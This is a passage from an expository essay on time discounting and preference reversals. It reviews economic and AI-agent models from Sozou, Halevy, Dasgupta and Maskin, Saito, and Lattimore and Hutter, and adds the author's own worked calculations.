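The second set of data, which was better suited to the question, came from M. E. Chávez and colleagues, who had given 1,284 Mexican students the same 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Gershman and Bhui compared seven models of these choices. The comparison decisively favored their own model, which has only two free parameters and in which the size of the reward determines both discounting and the variability of choices. When they fitted a more flexible hyperbolic model, larger rewards again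 led to less discounting and less variable choices. Students with a stronger effect on discounting tended to have a stronger effect on variability, although the correlation was only 0.21 in absolute value.

Their own experiment tested the effect of changing the variance of rewards while keeping their average and range the same. They recruited 221 people online and offered them hypothetical choices between $1 immediately and a larger amount, about $5 on average, after one to six months. The later amounts had a variance of 1.03 for one group and 4.97 for the other. The theory predicted that reward size would have less influence on choice variability in the higher-variance group, but the same influence on discounting in both groups. The results supported both predictions, though support for the first was modest (t = 2.22, p < 0.05).

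The experiment is also evidence against fixed simulation noise. If the participants' prior variance matched the variance of the offers, fixed noise would make α almost five times smaller in the second group (own calculation), so that group should have looked much more patient. Gershman and Bhui found no difference between the groups in the discounting parameter. Their theory can explain this result because it has the noise variance rise in proportion to the prior variance.

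In this experiment, the flexible hyperbolic model described the choices best, so their own model didn't repeat its decisive win on the Mexican data. Their assumptions are also inconsistent. They estimated each person's prior variance from the rewards that person saw, but set the prior mean to zero. A participant who had learned the range of the later rewards would have a prior mean of about $5, and on average would not discount a $5 reward at all.

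Gershman and Bhui acknowledge that the theory has trouble with losses. Under the theory, a delayed loss should shrink towards zero and so seem less bad, but people sometimes prefer to get a loss over with, and the magnitude effect can reverse for losses.

### Noise in tasks without a delay

In *Complexity and Time* (2025), Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea provide further evidence for noise but question its connection with the future. They found that hyperbolic discounting of money was strongly associated with inconsistent choices and with people's own uncertainty about their decisions, and it increased when the experimenters made the problems more complex. Almost the same hyperbolic pattern appeared in tasks that required similar calculations but in which payment was not delayed.

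In those tasks there was no future reward to imagine, so the noise can't have come from simulating distant events. It may come from the arithmetic of valuing a payment over many periods. Shrinkage towards a prior could still explain the pattern, but V(t) would measure how much harder the calculation gets as the number of periods grows. In that case, an experiment with money would be weak evidence of how well people foresee their distant lives, or of how they would discount a reward that required no calculation.

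### Perfect foresight in the two theories

Gabaix and Laibson, like Ortega and Tishby, attribute discounting to a limited ability to predict the future, but the two pairs reach opposite conclusions about an agent that predicts perfectly. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, a perfect forecaster has no noise in its forecasts, so D(t) is 1 at every delay and the agent doesn't discount. Ortega and Tishby's informed agent also predicts perfectly, but they assign it a weight of zero and infinite discounting.

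If practice reduces the noise variance to a tenth of its original value and leaves the prior unchanged, Gabaix and Laibson's weight at ten days rises from 0.50 to 0.91 (own calculation). Learning has the opposite effect on the weight of Ortega and Tishby's finite agent, which falls towards zero because it reflects how much the agent still has to learn.

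## Whether learning agents reverse their choices

Fitting a hyperbolic discount function to someone's choices on a single day doesn't show that they will later abandon a plan. *It will be worth it, in the end* sets out the usual prediction that they will, which assumes that the agent applies the same discount weights whenever it chooses. If the weights come from beliefs, what the agent learns may change them before the rewards are close.

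### The survival schedule two months later

An agent that considers every monthly survival chance equally likely gives promises due in 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 months the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Sozou illustrated these weights with promises of cake and wine. If the cake is worth 10 and the wine 15, the agent prefers cake today to wine in a month (10 to 7.5), but wine in three months to cake in two (3.75 to 3.33).

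Sozou wrote that such preferences may look inconsistent over time, although they maximise the expected reward. They do maximise it, but they don't show a reversal, because the agent states both on the same day and about different pairs of dates. Testing for a reversal requires offering the agent the second choice again two months later, when the cake is due.

If both promises have held until then, Bayes' rule divides each original weight by 1/3, the chance that a promise would last two months:

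| | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Weight after two months without a loss | 1 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Weight if the agent reuses its original schedule | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The wine is now worth 11.25, so the agent still prefers it to the cake. All the weights have tripled, so every comparison between fixed dates stays the same. An agent that reused its original schedule would value the wine at 7.5 and take the cake. It would have paid a little at the start to swap a promise of cake for one of wine, and would now pay again to swap back.

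Reusing the schedule makes sense when the risk is new. If a different person offers the agent cake now or wine in a month, the agent may learn nothing about this new promise from the survival of the old ones. Its weights are again 1 and 1/2, and it takes the cake. An observer who ignored the change of promiser would record a reversal, even though the agent hasn't broken a plan.

The evidence for hyperbolic discounting has a similar gap. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, noted that every experiment he knew of had taken place at a single point in time. These experiments found diminishing impatience, meaning that people mind a given delay less when it is further in the future, but they didn't test whether the same people later changed their minds about the same rewards.

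Dasgupta and Maskin (2004), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, also distinguish choices between different pairs of dates from repeated choices about one pair. But they claim Sozou's agent should become more patient about a fixed pair. Their example is a tax return that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. If nothing has removed the task as 1 April approaches, the agent lowers its estimate of the hazard, so they conclude it should be even more determined not to postpone the work.

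This reasoning counts the same evidence twice. The choice matters only if the task still exists on 1 April, so the agent had already assumed that the task would survive until then. In the example with cake and wine, the weight on month 3 is three quarters of the weight on month 2 both before and after the wait. The weight on a reward one month from the present does change, rising from 1/2 to 3/4.

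### Unknown risks and unknown tastes

Halevy proved a general version of this result by separating an agent's beliefs about survival from its taste for early rewards. Let S(s) be the chance, judged at the start, that a reward survives until date s, and let B be the agent's taste for early rewards as a function of delay. At a later time t, the weight on date s is

[S(s)/S(t)] × B(s − t).

When the agent compares two dates, S(t) cancels, so the passage of time affects the comparison only through the agent's taste, B. By Strotz's theorem, a Bayesian agent is therefore time-consistent if and only if B is exponential, whatever it believes about survival. If B is exponential with rate ρ, the overall discount rate at delay t is ρ plus the hazard rate at t, so it falls with delay whenever the hazard rate does.

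In one of Halevy's examples, some promises are genuine and the rest are worthless. Suppose a fifth are worthless and the agent doesn't prefer early rewards for their own sake. It takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, which it values at $88. If the payments are instead 30 and 31 days away, it values the $100 at $80 and the $110 at $88, so it plans to wait. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter described earlier, with β at 0.8, makes the same choices. When the thirtieth day comes and the $100 is available, the quasi-hyperbolic discounter takes it, but the Bayesian agent waits for the $110 because it now knows that the promise was genuine.

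Halevy also considered whether beliefs about death could produce diminishing impatience, given that mortality rises with age. In his model, people don't know how frail they are, and each year they survive is evidence that they are less frail than they feared. If the prior over frailty has the same exponential shape as Sozou's, the expected hazard falls with age only if it starts above the yearly growth rate of mortality. The mortality figures used earlier, 0.0006 a year at twenty and about 0.04 at 85, imply growth of about 6.5% a year. A twenty-year-old would therefore need an expected hazard above 6.5% a year, about a hundred times the actual figure (own calculation). This makes doubts about promises a more plausible source of diminishing impatience than beliefs about death.

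The economist Omar Azfar had already shown in *Rationalizing Hyperbolic Discounting* (1999) that whether an agent reverses its choices depends on what it is uncertain about. As Halevy reports, Azfar found that an agent with an unknown constant hazard makes time-consistent choices even though its apparent discount rate falls. He also noted that uncertainty about the discount rate itself leads to inconsistent choices. An agent learns about the hazard when a reward survives, but it learns nothing about which discount rate is right as time passes, so an agent that averages over possible discount rates will use the same average next year.

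The couple Constantine and Patience planned to wait for the fifteen units when both options were a day further off, but when that day comes they take the ten, because their tastes have not changed. The single agent that was unsure whether its daily survival chance was 0.5 or 0.8 made the same plan. After a day without a loss, however, the probability it assigns to 0.8 rises to 0.8/1.3, or 62%, and its expected survival chance rises to 0.685. Fifteen units tomorrow are then worth 10.27 today, more than the ten, so it keeps to the plan (own calculation).

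### Correct beliefs and a preference for certainty

Halevy's result assumes that agents maximise expected utility, so halving the chance of a reward halves its value. *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences* (Saito, 2015) examines what happens without this assumption. Saito considered agents that regard a reward today as certain and think the chance of receiving a later one falls steadily towards zero. If such an agent maximises expected utility, it never reverses its preference between two dated rewards. Saito concluded that models combining expected utility with a changing or unknown hazard can't explain real reversals.

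Many people don't treat probabilities this way. Someone might prefer a certain $100 to an 80% chance of $140, but a 20% chance of $140 to a 25% chance of $100. Economists call this the common ratio effect because both pairs have the same ratio of probabilities. An agent with these preferences can reverse its choice when the probabilities come from delay. Well in advance, it sees a 25% chance of receiving the $100 and a 20% chance of receiving the $140, which is due later, so it plans to wait for the $140. When the $100 falls due, it is certain, while the $140 still has only an 80% chance of arriving. The agent then abandons its plan and takes the $100, even though it has updated its beliefs correctly.

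Saito proved that the common ratio effect always leads to reversals of this kind and that, when time is continuous, the reversals also imply the effect. He cites experimental work by Thomas Epper, Helga Fehr-Duda and Adrian Bruhin, who found a strong correlation between how much people distort probabilities and how much their discount rates decline, but he notes that some other experiments found no such link.

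### Rewards that might come early

Dasgupta and Maskin obtained real reversals while keeping expected utility. In their model, the agent is uncertain when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The fruit will probably ripen at time T but may do so earlier, with probability q per day. Crows may eat it first, at a hazard rate r. If the fruit is worth V, its expected value at the start is

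V × [∫₀ᵀ q e^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) e^(−rT)].

Let the raspberries be worth 10 and probably ripen on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 13 and probably ripen on day 15. Set q at 0.04 and r at 0.1 per day for both. If the fruit is still there and nothing has ripened, the values are as follows (own calculation):

| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.74 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 6.52 | 6.50 |
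| 9 | 9.08 | 8.13 |

The bird starts at the blackberries and switches to the raspberries around day 5. At first, the blackberries have a 60% chance of ripening before day 15, which makes up for their later date. By day 9 that chance has fallen to 38%. The raspberries have also lost most of their chance of ripening early, but this matters little when they are due the next day. If neither fruit could ripen early, the bird would prefer the raspberries throughout.

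This bird changes its choice without breaking a plan. If it knew the probabilities, it would plan from the start to switch bushes if nothing had ripened, and it would gain nothing by preventing itself from switching.

The bird's choices become inconsistent when it acts on an evolved urge. Dasgupta and Maskin suppose that animals can judge the size and likely date of a reward but can't observe its chance of coming early. Evolution therefore gives them urges that suit typical conditions. In a laboratory where food never comes early, the same urges can make a bird give up a larger reward it should have waited for.

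Dasgupta and Maskin compare this account with experiments by Rachlin and Green, and by Ainslie, in which pigeons could peck a key that removed a later opportunity to switch. Few pigeons used it often in the early rounds. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that these birds learned from repeated experience to restrain an unhelpful urge. But pigeons with a fixed hyperbolic taste could learn the same thing, so the experiments are weak evidence that the urge evolved to deal with uncertain timing. Dasgupta and Maskin also find it puzzling that animals didn't evolve the ability to switch the urge off.

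### Reversals without a wish for commitment

The agents in *Myopia and Discounting* also reverse their choices, because their forecasts become more accurate as a reward approaches. An example is the earlier choice between a reward of 30 and one of 45 that comes ten days later, with the same prior and noise.

When the smaller reward is thirty days away, the weights are 1/4 and 1/5, so the average estimates are 7.5 and 9. The agent chooses the larger reward 55% of the time (own calculation). Once the smaller reward is available, the agent chooses the larger one 23% of the time, as calculated earlier.

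An observer who knows both values can predict this shift and might advise the agent to commit early. The agent expects no change in any particular direction, because a Bayesian's current estimate is its best guess of its later estimate. But it does expect to know more later. For all it knows, the rewards might really be worth 30 and 10, in which case waiting to decide would protect it from a mistake. Choosing later gives a better result on average over all the pairs of rewards that its prior allows, and committing early would lose that benefit. Gabaix and Laibson therefore attribute the reversals to imperfect foresight, not poor self-control.

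They compare their agents to naive hyperbolic discounters, who also don't want commitment because they don't foresee that they will change their minds. A lack of demand for commitment therefore doesn't show whether people have noisy forecasts or a hyperbolic taste. Demand for commitment is more informative, because an agent with noisy forecasts and no self-control problem has no reason to pay for fewer options. The evidence on this demand is mixed. Dasgupta and Maskin repeat Strotz's observation that people put their holiday savings into Christmas accounts that are hard to withdraw from. Halevy cites experiments by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Arijit Mukherji in which demand for commitment was quite limited.

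### Weights that belong to dates

A designer can also prevent reversals by giving each date a weight at the start and letting the agent only rescale all the weights by the same factor. This meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. The Bayesian survival schedule also meets the condition, with its weights rescaled by a factor of three after two months.

Power discounting, another example, gives date t the weight t^(−β), where t counts from the start of the agent's life, not from the present. If β is 1, an agent at step 10 gives a reward ten steps away half the weight of an immediate one. At step 100, it gives that half weight to a reward a hundred steps away. The agent becomes more far-sighted with age but never revises the relative weights of two dates.

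The parametric bandit agent can be treated in the same way. Its clock-time weight at the start is proportional to 1/(1 + 0.0884z). Suppose that each future turn keeps its original weight as the agent gains experience. After n turns, the weight on a reward z turns ahead, relative to the present, is

(1 + 0.0884n)/(1 + 0.0884(n + z)) = 1/(1 + k′z), with k′ = 0.0884/(1 + 0.0884n).

The weight halves at a delay of 1/k′, which rises from about 11 turns at the start to about 111 after a hundred turns (own calculation). The agent still discounts hyperbolically, but its curve becomes flatter, and it has no reason to reverse a choice.

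But this consistency comes from the assumption that turns keep their original weights. Ortega and Tishby's formula compares a past and a future of equal length, so it doesn't determine how an agent should weigh future turns after n turns have passed. The agent could instead apply its original hyperbola afresh on every turn. Or it could use the predictive information between its actual past and the next z turns, which for two unknown parameters is roughly log₂ n + log₂ z − log₂(n + z). The weight on the zth turn ahead is then proportional to 1/z − 1/(n + z).

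Suppose the agent can have one reward at turn 300 or another, half as large again, at turn 320. The agent waits if the weight on turn 320 is more than two thirds of the weight on turn 300:

| How the agent sets its weights | Relative weight of turn 320, judged at turn 100 | Judged at turn 280 (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn keeps its original weight | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The original hyperbola starts afresh | 0.91 | 0.61 |
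| Predictive information from the actual past | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Under all three methods the agent plans to wait, but it carries out the plan only if each turn keeps its original weight. The third method causes a reversal even though the agent's beliefs are Bayesian throughout, because its weights measure information rather than the chance of receiving a reward. Halevy's result doesn't cover such weights. In the bandit task, the agent never chooses between rewards that arrive at different times, so we can't tell from Ortega and Tishby's simulations which method describes their agent.

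Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated agents with built-in discount functions. They gave each agent a correct model of its environment so that learning couldn't affect the results. On every step, the agent could collect a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which took six consecutive steps. Over 200 steps, an agent earned 33,000 by always working for the large reward and 792 by always taking the small one.

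Agents with exponential discounting never departed from their plans. An agent with power discounting and β = 1.01 also kept to its plans, although its behaviour changed with age. It took the small reward for about a hundred steps, then alternated between the small and large rewards, and finally worked only for the large one. It earned 15,412.

The hyperbolic agents used discount weights of 1/(1+κt). The one with κ = 1.8 departed from its plan on all 200 steps. Each time, it planned to take the small reward once more and then start working towards the large one. It never started, and earned a total reward of 792.

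The inconsistency of hyperbolic discounting may not have caused this failure. With κ at 1.8, starting at once is worth 1000/(1 + 5 × 1.8), or 100, while waiting one step is worth 4 + 1000/(1 + 6 × 1.8), or about 89, so an exact planner would have started. Endless postponement should begin only when κ exceeds about 8 (own calculation). Lamont and colleagues used an approximate search that samples possible futures, and it may have undervalued a reward that requires six correct steps in a row. Their exponential agent with γ at 0.4 also took only the small reward, although starting work was worth more than 10 to it and the small rewards less than 7 (own calculation). They also report that the hyperbolic agents were far-sighted when κ was above 1.8 and short-sighted when it was below, which conflicts with their formula, in which a larger κ means steeper discounting.

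Even an agent that really is inconsistent can avoid endless delay if it foresees its own behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter treat such an agent as a series of players, one for each step, each anticipating what the next will do. In their example of the agent that looks only two steps ahead, two plans are stable. The agent either collects a reward of 1/2 on the first step or waits and collects 2/3 on the second. The first player prefers 2/3 and can safely wait, because under that plan the second player expects the third to wait and so collects the reward immediately.
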